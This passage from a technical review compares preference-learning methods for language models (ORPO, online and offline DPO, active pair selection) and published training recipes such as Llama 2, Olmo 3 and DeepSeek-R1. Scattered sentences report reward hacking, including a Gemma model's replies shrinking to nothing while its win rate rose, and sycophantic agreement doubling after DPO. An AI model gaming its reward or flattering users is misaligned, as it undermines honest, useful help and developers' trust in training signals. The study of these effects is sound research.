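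These methods use the same information in the demonstrations as SFT does, but they use it differently. SFT trains the model to continue other people's text one token at a time, while these methods also train it on its own complete responses and correct the ways in which those differ from the demonstrations. But a reward learned this way mostly separates the model's responses from the demonstrator's, which is not quite the same as separating good responses from bad ones. Wiliński and colleagues' classifier was quite good at telling demonstrations from another model's responses, but when it picked the best of 16 responses from that model, a judge preferred its choice to a random one only 58% of the time.

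### Combining the losses instead

A simpler approach is to train the policy by imitation and on comparisons at the same time, without learning a separate reward. The best-known example is ORPO, from Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*. They noticed that SFT on preferred responses also makes the rejected ones more probable, since both are in the same general style. Their loss therefore adds a penalty:

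L_ORPO = −log π(y⁺|x) − λ log σ(log odds(y⁺|x) − log odds(y⁻|x))

Here odds(y|x) = P / (1 − P), where P is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities, and λ sets the weight of the comparison. If P is 0.8 for the preferred response and 0.5 for the rejected one, the odds are 4 and 1, and the comparison adds 0.22λ to the loss. ORPO needs no reference policy and no earlier SFT stage.

In the original experiments, ORPO beat SFT followed by DPO. A 2.7-billion-parameter model won 71.8% of its matches on the AlpacaEval benchmark with ORPO and 50.6% with the two-stage method. But the two-stage baseline was weak. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, it produced text that the researchers couldn't evaluate.

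A later comparison reversed the result. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on UltraFeedback in several ways, with a similar training budget and tuned settings for each. The preferred responses also served as the demonstrations. The win rates are from a newer version of AlpacaEval that corrects for length:

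| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 6.7% |
| ORPO in a single stage | 14.8% |
| SFT, then ORPO | 13.4% |
| SFT, then ORPO without its SFT term | 24.1% |
| SFT, then DPO | 23.4% |

Running SFT before ORPO didn't help until the researchers also removed the SFT term from ORPO's loss. This may be because, once the model clearly favors the preferred response, the comparison term has little left to correct, while the SFT term still trains the model to copy that response word for word. Gorbatovski and colleagues also point out that the comparison term already rewards making the preferred response more probable, so the SFT term may be redundant.

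Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, reach the opposite conclusion with separate datasets. They prove that for some datasets, training with DPO and then SFT, the reverse of the usual order, leaves the combined loss a fixed distance above its best value, however long each stage lasts. Choosing one of the two losses at random at each step avoids this. However, a lower combined loss doesn't guarantee a more useful assistant.

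The experiments included the usual order, supervised fine-tuning followed by preference optimization. They used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 24,000 demonstrations from GPT-4 and 6,000 comparisons. After sequential training, the model's responses beat the preferred responses in the comparison dataset 57–66% of the time. With random switching, they won 86–88% of the time, with the same number of passes through the data and little extra computation.

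The sample responses suggest a reason for the large gap. When asked what goes in a tackle box, the sequentially trained model began, "Lures for fish. And stuff." The comparison data seem to have replaced GPT-4's thorough style with a more casual one. A GPT-4 judge then compared the responses, and it may well favor GPT-4's style. *PAFT* (2024) similarly argues that sequential training tends to lose much of what the model learned from SFT, so it trains an SFT model and a DPO model in parallel and then merges them.

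These results may differ because of how good the demonstrations were relative to the comparison data. In Fernando and colleagues' experiments and in the robot experiments, the demonstrations were probably better than anything in the comparisons, so it helped to keep learning from them. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' experiment, the demonstrations were the preferred responses themselves, so they added nothing in the second stage.

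In *Learning to Align, Aligning to Learn*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2025) use a reward model to score a reference answer alongside several attempts by the model being trained. The further the reference scores above the group's average, the more strongly the model imitates it. If the reference scores below average, the model moves away from it. They report a 5% relative improvement over GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm without the imitation term. Their method improves imitation but isn't joint reward learning, because the reference answers don't help to learn the reward.

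### The case for separate stages

The sequential pipeline is simpler and takes less computation. Developers can run SFT once, fit a reward model once, and check each before going on. Li and colleagues acknowledge that joint training may need significantly more computation, because the reward model and the policy must keep changing together. Combining two losses takes less computation than joint training, but not always much less. When Fernando and colleagues computed both losses at every step, training took up to 58% longer than sequential training. Randomly switching between the losses avoided most of that extra time, although it still used an SFT model as the reference policy.

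People may also be worse at writing than at judging. Joint training works best if the demonstrations are at least as good as what the model can already produce. If judges would prefer the model's reply to the human writer's 70% of the time, a method that automatically ranks the writer's reply first gets 70% of those pairs wrong, and every error favors the writer. Ibarz and colleagues' automatic comparisons were harmful in Breakout for this reason.

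Sequential training starts from the same poor demonstrations, but it uses them only in the first stage, and with a small β the comparisons can largely override them. In joint training, the demonstrations keep pulling the reward toward the writers' level unless the developer lowers their weight. This problem should grow as models improve, because fewer people will be able to write better replies than the model. The experiments above mostly avoided it by using demonstrations from a stronger model or responses that judges had already preferred.

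## Language-model experiments: which comparisons to ask for

As models become better than the people who write their demonstrations, training depends more on the comparisons, so it matters more which pairs of responses the judges see. In most experiments, pairs sampled from the current model work better, provided that the model can already write good responses. It is less clear whether developers should also choose carefully among those pairs. The main negative result comes from a selection rule that doesn't account for the learner's uncertainty, and some rules that do have performed better.

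### Online and offline DPO on the same human data

Earlier studies often compared offline DPO with a different online algorithm, so either the data or the algorithm could explain the result. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) used DPO for both offline and online training of Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts. Offline DPO learned directly from a dataset of human comparisons. For online DPO, they fitted a reward model to those same comparisons and used it to score 25 summaries that the policy wrote for each post. The highest- and lowest-scoring summaries became a new pair.

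Both versions started from the same SFT model and used the same settings and number of training steps. Online DPO had a higher win rate, as judged by GPT-4o. The gap stayed at about 10 to 12 percentage points even when the researchers cut the number of human comparisons.

This is puzzling, because nobody answered any new questions. The reward model learned about people's preferences from the old comparisons, so its labels can't add to what those contain. In theory, RLHF and DPO should also reach the same policy. Swamy and colleagues considered five explanations for the gap and found none of them sufficient:

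| Possible explanation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Fresh responses contain new information about preferences | The labels came from a reward model fitted to the old comparisons |
| Offline DPO fails to stay close to the SFT model | Both versions used the same penalty, and adding a KL penalty to DPO closes only part of the gap |
| Extra samples make the optimization easier | Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely helped |
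| Reward models make better use of varied data | Online training still improved the offline DPO model when all the comparisons came from the SFT model |
| Reward models generalize better to unfamiliar responses | They also do better on familiar ones, which still needs explaining |

The paper's own explanation is that judging is easier than generating. A reward model gives one score to a finished summary, while a policy has to get every token right. With the same data and underlying network, the reward model predicted held-out preferences better than the reward implied by a DPO policy. A reward model much smaller than the policy was also about as good at picking the best of several summaries as one the same size as the policy. So the comparisons may be enough to learn a fairly simple reward model, and online training then only has to search among policies that score well under it, while offline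 DPO has to search among all policies.

If this is right, online training should have no advantage when judging is as hard as generating. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. When summaries were only two words long, online training added at most about one percentage point. In the second test, the reward was a summary's overlap with a human-written reference. A judge needs to know the reference to apply that standard, and a model that knows the reference could write it out. Online training added nothing here, but that would also happen if the reward model couldn't predict the overlap for new summaries, so this test can't distinguish between the two explanations.

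The online and offline pairs in the main experiment also differed in more than freshness. Each online pair was the best and worst of 25 summaries, so the two probably differed more in quality than those in a typical human comparison. In a follow-up, the researchers replaced the human dataset with pairs of the SFT model's own summaries, labeled by GPT-4o. One online round starting from the SFT model then only matched offline DPO. Offline DPO may therefore have done worse in the main experiment partly because other models wrote many of the summaries in its dataset. However, the follow-up also replaced the human labels with labels from GPT-4o, the same model that judged the results.

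### New labels in every round

Swamy and colleagues mostly show how to get more out of comparisons that have already been labeled. Kim and colleagues' experiments come closer to choosing which comparisons to ask for. Their theory predicts that on-policy sampling improves its own coverage. In each of five rounds, a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model wrote two summaries of each post, a larger reward model labeled the pair, and DPO updated the policy. The offline learner instead made five passes over the pairs from the first round.

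On-policy DPO improved quickly and kept improving, while offline DPO leveled off early and got worse after its first pass through the data. This fits the theory, which predicts an advantage for on-policy learning even when both learners get the same number of labels. But here the on-policy learner got five times as many labels, so the experiment can't show how much of its advantage came from better comparisons rather than more labels.

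The same imbalance affects their general-chat test, which used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 32.0% before training, 41.3% after three passes of offline DPO and 45.4% after three on-policy rounds. Offline DPO did slightly better on some other benchmarks, including TruthfulQA (57.2% against 55.5%).

Kim and colleagues also tested the effect of moving the reference policy. They used REBEL, which fits differences in reward and penalizes movement away from the previous round's policy, so the original SFT model constrains the policy less with every round. REBEL's win rate peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. A version that subtracts the reward the policy has already absorbed kept improving, reaching 44.1%. These differences are small but in the direction the researchers predicted.

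### When other models' responses work better

According to the theory of coverage, fresh samples should matter most when good responses are rare under the SFT model. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, had already found this pattern in experiments with artificial rewards. They varied how out of date the responses were when the model trained on them. In one task, shorter responses got higher rewards, so the best responses were very unlikely under the SFT model. Fresher samples led to faster learning and better results. In another task, the best responses were of average length for the dataset, which the SFT model often produced, and freshness made little difference.

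Fresher samples helped most when the target was again a short response and the comparisons came mostly from a different distribution than the SFT model's own responses. They also helped with a reward model meant to imitate human preferences. As in Swamy and colleagues' main experiment, a reward model fitted to old comparisons scored the new samples, so these results are more about training than about which comparisons to ask for.

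But a model that rarely writes good responses won't provide good pairs, even when they are freshly sampled. *InCo-DPO* (2025) compares pairs sampled from the model itself with pairs from Qwen2.5-72B, a much stronger model. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) trains each model for two rounds and tries all four combinations of on-policy and off-policy pairs across those rounds.

| Model | Pairs that worked better | Source |
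|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | Off-policy | *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* |
| Zephyr | Off-policy first, then on-policy | *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* |
| Mistral 7B after SFT | Off-policy | *InCo-DPO* |
| Llama 3 | On-policy | Both |
| Gemma 2 9B, already instruction-tuned | On-policy | *InCo-DPO* |

The Qwen responses earned much higher rewards than Mistral's own, so Mistral probably had more to learn from them. DemPref similarly offers the demonstration as a third option. A developer could use responses from a stronger model in the first round, as worked for Zephyr, and switch to on-policy pairs once the model has improved.

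The benefit of on-policy pairs may also depend on the task. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) keeps the algorithm fixed and concludes that on-policy pairs mostly help on tasks with a right answer, such as mathematics, and make little difference to open-ended writing. That is hard to reconcile with the large gap Swamy and colleagues found on summarization, unless much of that gap came from how they constructed the pairs.

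*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) shows that a preference pair can be useful even if the model could already do better than both responses, as long as one is clearly better than the other. It applies DPO to an 8-billion-parameter model from the Tülu 3 family, using pairs written by weaker models. When a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the preferred responses, the trained model scored on average 0.4 points higher than with Tülu 3's own preference data, even though the preferred responses in that data were much better. In another version, the preferred responses came from a Llama model that was worse at grade-school math than the model being trained, and training still raised math accuracy by 5.5 points.

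### Choosing pairs with a large predicted gap

Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, tested a selection rule based on such gaps. At each step, the current model wrote two responses to each of several thousand prompts. The researchers selected 128 pairs for GPT-4 to label, then retrained the model on all the labels so far. They compared random selection with two criteria. One was entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over different responses to a prompt. The other was the reward gap that the DPO model itself predicted between the two responses.

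One model had to write positive movie reviews, and its win rate is against the original model. The other wrote summaries that competed with human-written ones. The table shows average win rates over nine runs:

| Task and number of labels | Random | High entropy | Large gap | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 256 | 76% | 74% | 82% | 81% |
| Reviews, 512 | 84% | 84% | 87% | 89% |
| Reviews, 768 | 88% | 89% | 90% | 92% |
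| Summaries, 256 | 55% | 57% | 56% | 55% |
| Summaries, 384 | 55% | 56% | 58% | 59% |
| Summaries, 512 | 56% | 58% | 60% | 59% |

The gap criterion produced most of the improvement, and entropy alone did about as well as random selection. There was no clear difference between the rules in the first batch of 128, as expected, because a DPO model predicts a gap of zero for every pair before training.

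Choosing pairs with large gaps can help because DPO, like reward-model training, learns most from the pairs the model ranks wrongly. The rule therefore works best if the model is often confidently wrong, and Muldrew and colleagues found many such mistakes among the pairs the rule selected.

Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, tested a similar rule on newer models. The rule first selects the prompts with the highest entropy, then the pairs with the largest predicted gap. They used four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, prompts about harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions, and judges ranging from a weak reward model to GPT-5. Each result is an average over three runs.

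The rule did not consistently beat random selection, which had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, judge and model, including all six with a GPT-5-family judge. With GPT-5-mini judging harmlessness, for example, Qwen3-1.7B won 85% of comparisons against the SFT model after training on random pairs and 66% after training on selected pairs. Selection also lengthened each cycle of labeling and training from 9 seconds to 181.

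The rule's clearest benefit was preventing collapse. When Gemma-2B trained on random pairs for harmlessness, its accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another. Results varied so much between runs that some probably collapsed and others didn't. With selected pairs, accuracy hardly changed. But the rule didn't always protect accuracy. On general instructions, with the weak reward model as judge, Llama-3.2-3B lost an average of 9.4 points with selected pairs and gained 1.1 with random ones.

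In one case of collapse, Gemma's replies shrank from about 206 characters to zero, while its win rate rose above 70%. Fresh labels corrected reward hacking in the Atari experiments, but a flawed judge will make the same errors in fresh labels.

### Why a large gap is not information gain

The rule that Oh and colleagues call uncertainty-based depends on the predicted reward gap between two responses, not on uncertainty about the reward. Suppose the model predicts that response A has a reward 4 points higher than response B. If that gap is certain, the predicted chance that a person chooses A is 98%, and their answer provides no information about the reward function. Now suppose that the 4 is the average gap under two equally plausible reward functions, one in which A is 10 points better and one in which it is 2 points worse. A single answer then provides 0.73 bits of information about which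 function is correct. The rule ranks the two questions equally because the predicted gap is the same.

Selecting prompts by entropy doesn't fix this. A request for a poem about the sea has high entropy because the model could write many different poems, but people might like them all equally. The entropy estimate also sums the log-probabilities of all tokens in a response, so it tends to favor prompts with long answers.

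The negative result is therefore evidence against choosing pairs by entropy and predicted gap, but it doesn't refute the robot rule. It also doesn't explain why choosing pairs this way worked for Muldrew and colleagues. One possible reason is that they used at most 768 labels, and the choice of pairs should matter most when there are few labels. Newer models may also be confidently wrong less often, which would leave fewer useful mistakes to find this way. Oh and colleagues suggest that random pairs from a strong model are already varied and informative enough.

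### Rules that use uncertainty

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, look for pairs where the learner can't yet tell which response is better. Their simpler rule estimates the reward difference within each pair, together with a margin of error, and picks the pair with the largest value of

margin of error − |estimated difference|

A pair with an estimated difference of 1 and a margin of 3 scores 3 − 1 = 2, while a pair with an estimated difference of 6 and a margin of 4 scores 4 − 6 = −2. The size of the second difference is less certain, but it is already clear which response is better.

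Zhao and Jun show how many labels this can save. Suppose there are ten separate differences to learn, nine of size 1 and one of size 0.1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, their rule needs about 110 labels. A standard method that uses only the margins of error needs about 1,000, because it keeps collecting labels for all ten differences until it has settled the smallest.

That theorem counts the labels needed for the learner to get every comparison right, which isn't quite what a developer needs. Most of those 110 labels go to the difference of 0.1, where a mistake loses very little reward. Choosing questions by information gain would give such a question low priority because people's answers to it are nearly random.

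Zhao and Jun tested their selection rule on human comparisons of chatbot replies. Reward functions learned from the comparisons it selected consistently predicted held-out choices better than those learned using random selection or four other active methods. Zhao and Jun also used each reward function to pick the best of eight responses. Their rule did better with both judges at every labeling budget, though some differences were within the margin of error. They trained only a linear reward function on features from a frozen Gemma model, which is close to DemPref's setup, and did not train a policy.

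*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) went further and trained policies on the selected pairs. Thirty language models answered each prompt, several small reward networks scored every response, and an AI judge labeled one pair per prompt. The spread of the networks' scores served as the margin of error. The best results came from two new selection rules that combine uncertainty with a large gap between the two responses' scores. Policies trained on these pairs matched or beat policies trained on datasets built without active selection, with as little as one-sixth of the labels. The new rules also did better than InfoMax, which selects the most uncertain comparison regardless of response quality.

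The rules can pick different comparisons from the same estimates. Suppose response A has an estimated reward of 3 ± 0.5, B has 1 ± 0.5, and C has 1 ± 2. InfoMax picks B and C because either could be clearly better. Information gain would pick the same pair if the two extremes of each pair's reward gap are equally likely, with 0.61 bits for B and C against 0.38 for A and C. DeltaUCB, one of the new rules, picks the pair with the largest plausible gap, which is A and C, since A could be as high as 3.5 and C as low as −1.

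Comparing B and C teaches the learner more about the reward, but comparing A and C may improve the policy more, because DPO trains the policy directly on the compared pair. If A wins, the policy learns to prefer the best response so far, and if C wins, the learner has found a response that may be better. In DemPref, a separate planner finds the best path after the learner has estimated the reward, so the comparisons only need to improve that estimate. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because the new rules also produced better reward models.

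The success of these rules supports having language models propose many candidates and using uncertainty to choose among them. It isn't evidence for on-policy sampling, because the responses came from a fixed pool of 30 models.

### What changes between robots and language models

In most of these experiments, a model provided the labels. This removes much of the reason to choose questions by information gain, which avoids questions that people find hard. A reward model used as a judge gives the same answer every time, even if its scores for two responses differ by only 0.001. If the learner only has to match that judge, any question whose two answers it predicts are equally likely provides a full bit of information.

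A chatbot used as a judge can be less consistent. Muldrew and colleagues had two OpenAI models judge the same 50 pairs twice. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times for more than 90% of the pairs, but GPT-3.5 did so for only about 60%, barely above the 50% expected from random choices. The researchers chose GPT-4, which made their labels more reliable and reduced the benefit of avoiding difficult pairs.

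Language-model developers also select questions in large batches. DemPref updates its reward estimate after every answer, while Muldrew and colleagues chose 128 pairs before seeing any of the new labels. If a learner's main uncertainty is whether people want warmth, all 128 pairs might test for warmth when a few dozen would have been enough. Random selection tends to avoid this repetition, which may be one reason it is hard to outperform. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) addresses the problem by combining uncertainty with a bonus for varied prompts.

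Another obstacle is the lack of a belief over reward functions. Even a simple bell-curve belief over all the weights needs one number for every pair of weights, or about 5 × 10¹⁹ numbers for a 7-billion-parameter model. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) limits the belief to a small set of directions in which the weights can change. With 100 directions, the belief needs 10,000 numbers. The method updates the belief after each answer and draws sample reward models from it to calculate information gain. In simulated control tasks, it learned from comparisons at least as efficiently as four other ways of estimating uncertainty and ran much faster. The approach might work for a language model's reward model, but the experiments didn't test that.

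The value of choosing comparisons carefully also depends on what each label costs. Oh and colleagues' extra three minutes of computing per cycle are hard to justify when an AI judge can label more random pairs in that time. If the labels come from doctors checking medical advice, a rule that saves even a modest share of the labels could easily be worth the extra computing time.

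## Published training recipes: what developers do

When people supplied the feedback, developers collected far more comparisons than demonstrations. Now that language models supply most of it, the recipes with published counts use several times as many demonstrations as comparisons. This reversal suggests that cost shapes the recipes at least as much as any theory about priors. A shared recipe shows what developers found workable, but its order and proportions may not be the best. Some developers also publish ablations, which change or leave out one part of the training and provide better evidence.

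### Seven recipes side by side

InstructGPT and Llama 2 are closest to the robot experiments, because people wrote the demonstrations and judged the comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. Labelers also ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, which gives at least 200,000 comparisons. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, used 27,540 demonstrations and more than 1.4 million comparisons, or about 51 comparisons per demonstration. They stopped collecting demonstrations and moved the annotators to comparisons when the fine-tuned model's responses were often as good as human-written ones.

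In the newer recipes, models do most of this work. The Allen Institute for AI has published two fully open recipes. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes the first, and *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) reports 272,898 comparisons in the Tülu 3 dataset. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the second. Olmo 3 has a Think version, which writes out its reasoning before answering, and an Instruct version, which answers directly. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and *Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of small models from the French company Mistral.

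| Recipe | Demonstrations and who wrote them | Comparisons and who judged them | Pairs from the current model? | Repeated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | About 13,000; people | Rankings for about 33,000 prompts; people | Mostly from SFT models | Partly |
| Llama 2 | 27,540; people | 1,418,091; people | Yes, from recent versions | Yes, five versions |
| Tülu 3 (8B) | 939,344; mostly models | 272,898; mostly a GPT-4o judge | Some | No |
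| Olmo 3 Think (7B) | 2,268,468; models | 200,000; no judge | No | No |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | 2,152,112; mostly models | 259,922; about half a GPT-4.1 judge, half no judge | No | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Thousands, then about 800,000; mostly models | 66,000 for helpfulness; DeepSeek-V3 | Undisclosed | Two rounds of SFT and reinforcement learning |
| Ministral 3 Instruct | Number undisclosed; learned from Mistral Medium 3 | Number undisclosed; a reward model | Yes | New pairs throughout |

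Tülu 3 has about 3 demonstrations per comparison, Olmo 3 Instruct has 8 and Olmo 3 Think has 11. Raghavendra and colleagues' experiments favored using more comparisons than demonstrations, but they assumed that the two cost the same. A developer who can generate demonstrations cheaply has less reason to limit their number. The Olmo 3 Think demonstrations also mainly teach the model to solve problems, since about two-thirds of them are mathematics or code, and they provide little information about what people prefer.

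### Demonstrations written by other models

Unlike a person with a joystick, a model can demonstrate fluently, but its demonstrations reflect whatever its own developers trained it to do.

For Olmo 3 Think, Ettinger and colleagues used QwQ-32B to generate most of the reasoning about mathematics and code, and DeepSeek-R1 to answer the chat prompts. They ran newly generated code against tests, checked whether responses followed precise instructions, and discarded the failures. Many prompts appear with up to 16 different responses, which should help prevent the memorization that hurt Liu and colleagues' overtrained model. They trained for two epochs, while Ouyang and colleagues used 16 for InstructGPT. InstructGPT's validation loss showed overfitting after one epoch, but longer training still improved people's ratings.

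Mistral's demonstrations contain more information than ordinary text because its method, logit distillation, trains the smaller model to match the larger model's probabilities for each possible next word. Suppose the larger model gives "sleep" a probability of 0.6 and "rest" a probability of 0.4. An ordinary demonstration shows only the word that the larger model produced, so the smaller model would need many demonstrations to learn how often each word is appropriate.

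*Ministral 3* also compares two versions of the larger model as teachers, one trained only with SFT and one that then went through preference training. It reports that the second was always a substantially better teacher, and that the benefit persisted after the smaller model's own preference training. So the smaller model gets information from comparisons through its demonstrations, before it learns from any comparisons directly. In the robotics work, a person provided demonstrations and comparisons separately, but here the two signals overlap. The counts in the table therefore understate how much the newer recipes rely on comparisons.

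### Comparisons without a judge

To make the preference pairs for Olmo 3 Think, the researchers had a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 0.6-billion-parameter one answer the same prompts, and always labeled the larger model's response as better. This follows *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, which proposes that a pair is useful as long as one response is clearly better than the other.

In an ablation on a 7-billion-parameter model, training on pairs worked better than further SFT. The model's average score on ten benchmarks was 70.3 after SFT. Further SFT on the larger Qwen model's responses lowered it to 64.5, and all ten scores fell. DPO on the same responses, paired with the smaller model's, raised it to 72.9. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that further SFT lowered the scores because these responses were worse than the demonstrations the model had already learned from. The result supports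 the roboticists' view that comparisons can still help after demonstrations stop helping. But the benchmarks mostly measure reasoning and knowledge, and the pairs were not based on expressed preferences.

For Olmo 3 Instruct, the researchers also tried pairs labeled by a GPT judge. They first updated the pipeline from the previous Olmo release with a better judge and better models to write the responses:

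| Comparisons used for DPO | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 51.9 |
| Previous release's comparisons | 55.5 |
| Newer judge and newer models | 55.4 |
| The same, with weak models added | 56.3 |
| The same, always rejecting the worst response | 57.4 |
| Unjudged pairs only | 57.6 |
| Unjudged and judged pairs | 60.4 |

Better models didn't help, probably because all the responses were good and the two in each pair had become too similar. The theory predicts this when paired responses are nearly equal in quality. The gain from combining both kinds of pairs is less certain than it looks, because more than two-thirds of it comes from a single reasoning benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard.

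DPO can also teach the model any other difference between the large and the small Qwen model. Larger models write longer responses, for example, so the researchers removed chat pairs whose responses differed in length by more than 100 tokens. This lowered some scores after DPO but led to better ones after reinforcement learning. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a less visible side effect. The rate at which the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model sycophantically agrees with users more than doubled after DPO and stayed high after reinforcement learning. Training only on the judged pairs led to less sycophantic agreement than training only on the unjudged ones.

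Using more than one pair of models may dilute such quirks. In one set of experiments from *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), DPO improved the average benchmark score by 0.55 points with a single pair of models and by 1.45 with many pairs, but most of that difference came from one of the seven benchmarks.

Adding more comparisons also didn't always improve Olmo 3. Scores on chat and logic puzzles peaked at around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs and then stalled or fell, while mathematics scores kept improving for longer. In DemPref, each additional answer helps less but never hurts on average, as long as the model of the person is right. DPO has no such guarantee, so Ettinger and colleagues chose the number of pairs by trial and error.

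Mistral used on-policy DPO, with a reward model as the judge. The loss uses the reward model's estimate of the probability that each response is better, instead of labeling one the winner and the other the loser. If the reward model gives the first response an 88% chance of being better, the loss is lowest when the trained model's implied preference for that response is also 88%, so training doesn't keep pushing the preference toward 100%.

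*Ministral 3* reports that training on fresh pairs of the current model's responses worked significantly better than SFT alone or DPO on fixed pairs, but it gives no figures. Fresh pairs were especially useful for reducing responses that repeat themselves endlessly. A fixed dataset of other models' responses might never include one, but the current model's samples did, and the researchers automatically marked them as losers. Fresh comparisons corrected the Atari systems' reward hacking in the same way.

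According to *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), the Allen Institute for AI built the 378,301 pairs for its earlier OLMo 2 1B on-policy, from that model's own SFT version. Ettinger and colleagues say they used just two Qwen models for Olmo 3 Think because the earlier pipeline needs a varied pool of models, and few open models write out their reasoning. So the switch away from on-policy pairs is not evidence that they work worse.

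### Where open comparison data come from

Djuhera and colleagues examined five open datasets of comparisons:

| Dataset | Size | Where the preferences come from |
|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | 272,898 pairs | A mixture of earlier datasets and new responses |
| UltraFeedback | Over 60,000 prompts | GPT-4 scored responses from 17 models |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | Over 55,000 pairs | Working code beats the same code with bugs added |
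| ORPO | 44,218 pairs | A mixture of earlier datasets, keeping high-scoring responses |
| HelpSteer2 | 10,681 prompts | Over 1,000 people rated the responses |

People supplied the preferences directly only in the smallest of these datasets. The datasets also overlap, since TuluDPO includes much of UltraFeedback, and both versions of Olmo 3 reuse UltraFeedback prompts. Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 also come from the same institute, so although both run SFT before DPO, they are hardly independent evidence that this order works.

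Djuhera and colleagues then scored every response with a separate reward model. In all but the code dataset, its scores matched only 70–80% of the recorded preferences. They treat the mismatches as mostly errors in the recorded preferences, but the reward model can be wrong too, and InstructGPT's human labelers agreed with one another about as often. Some of the mismatches probably involve responses of nearly equal quality.

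Removing the disputed pairs did help, though. The researchers applied this filter along with others for the quality and topic of the prompts, and combined the remaining pairs from the five datasets into UltraMix. It has 30% fewer pairs than TuluDPO, the best of the five. A Llama model's average score over 14 benchmarks was 50.1 after SFT, 54.0 after DPO on TuluDPO and 56.0 after DPO on UltraMix. UltraMix also scored higher on the seven other models they tested.

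A smaller experiment tested the filter alone on a newer dataset, HelpSteer3. Keeping only the pairs on which the reward model agreed raised the Llama model's average by 0.7 points, while keeping only the pairs with the largest gaps in reward lowered it by 1.1. Larger gaps helped in the Olmo 3 results, but Ettinger and colleagues widened them by generating worse responses and didn't have to discard any data, whereas the second filter here discarded 60% of it.

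### The best samples become new demonstrations

In DemPref, the demonstrations come first and never change. Llama 2's developers instead used comparisons to make new demonstrations, through a method called rejection sampling. The model generated several responses to each prompt, and the developers fine-tuned it on the one that a reward model trained on the comparisons scored highest. They used only this method for the first four versions after SFT, then added PPO for the fifth. Only the largest model generated these responses, and the developers fine-tuned the smaller models on its best ones.

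Repeating the cycle can quickly make a rare response common. Suppose the model gives a warm reply to the user panicking about her presentation once in 400 times, and the reward model always picks a warm reply if there is one. With 10 samples per round, the first round has a 2.5% chance of producing a warm reply. If fine-tuning reproduces the chosen replies, 2.5% of the next version's replies are warm. The share grows to 22% after the second round and 92% after the third. Three rounds give the same result as picking the best of 1,000 samples from the original model.

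In practice, neither the reward model nor the fine-tuning is that accurate. Every week, Touvron and colleagues collected new human comparisons of responses from recent versions of the model, because a reward model becomes less accurate on responses unlike those it learned from. They also found that imitating only the previous version's best samples made the model lose some abilities, such as the third version becoming worse at writing rhyming poems. They fixed this by including the best samples from all earlier versions, much as Rho and colleagues' robots kept imitating all their successful attempts.

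### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

For some tasks a program can check the response, so training needs neither a person nor a reward model to judge it. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero this way, applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model without SFT. It rewarded the model only for correct final answers and for following the required format. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 16% to 78%.

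R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read, though, and it mixed languages. Guo and colleagues therefore began R1 with an SFT stage of only a few thousand examples, which also made early reinforcement learning more stable. Some of the examples were R1-Zero responses that people had cleaned up. This stage raised the score on an instruction-following test from 47% to 72% but lowered accuracy on AIME to 59%. Reinforcement learning then brought AIME accuracy back up to 74%.

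The demonstrations supplied some information about what people find readable, which the rule does not contain. R1-Zero could already produce the right answers, so this use of demonstrations is closer to the roboticists' idea of a prior than the experiments in which SFT mainly made good answers possible.

R1 then went through a second round. The developers kept about 600,000 correct reasoning samples from the model, added 200,000 examples of other tasks such as writing, and fine-tuned the original pretrained model on all of them. The final reinforcement learning combined rule-based rewards with reward models for helpfulness and safety, and raised the score on AlpacaEval by about 25 points. The developers used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps because longer use led to reward hacking.

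A model that skips SFT may still have been trained on demonstrations during pretraining. Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 RL-Zero, their own version of R1-Zero, and it also improved greatly at mathematics. But they had deliberately put instructions and worked reasoning into the last part of pretraining. They also compared two early pretrained models, and the one trained on too little reasoning didn't learn to backtrack or check its answers.

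Olmo 3's reinforcement learning also drops the penalty for moving away from the reference policy, a choice the researchers describe as common practice. Without the penalty, the formula that makes the SFT model a prior no longer applies. The earlier stages then matter only because they determine which responses the model is likely to sample when reinforcement learning starts.

### Comparisons before or after reinforcement learning

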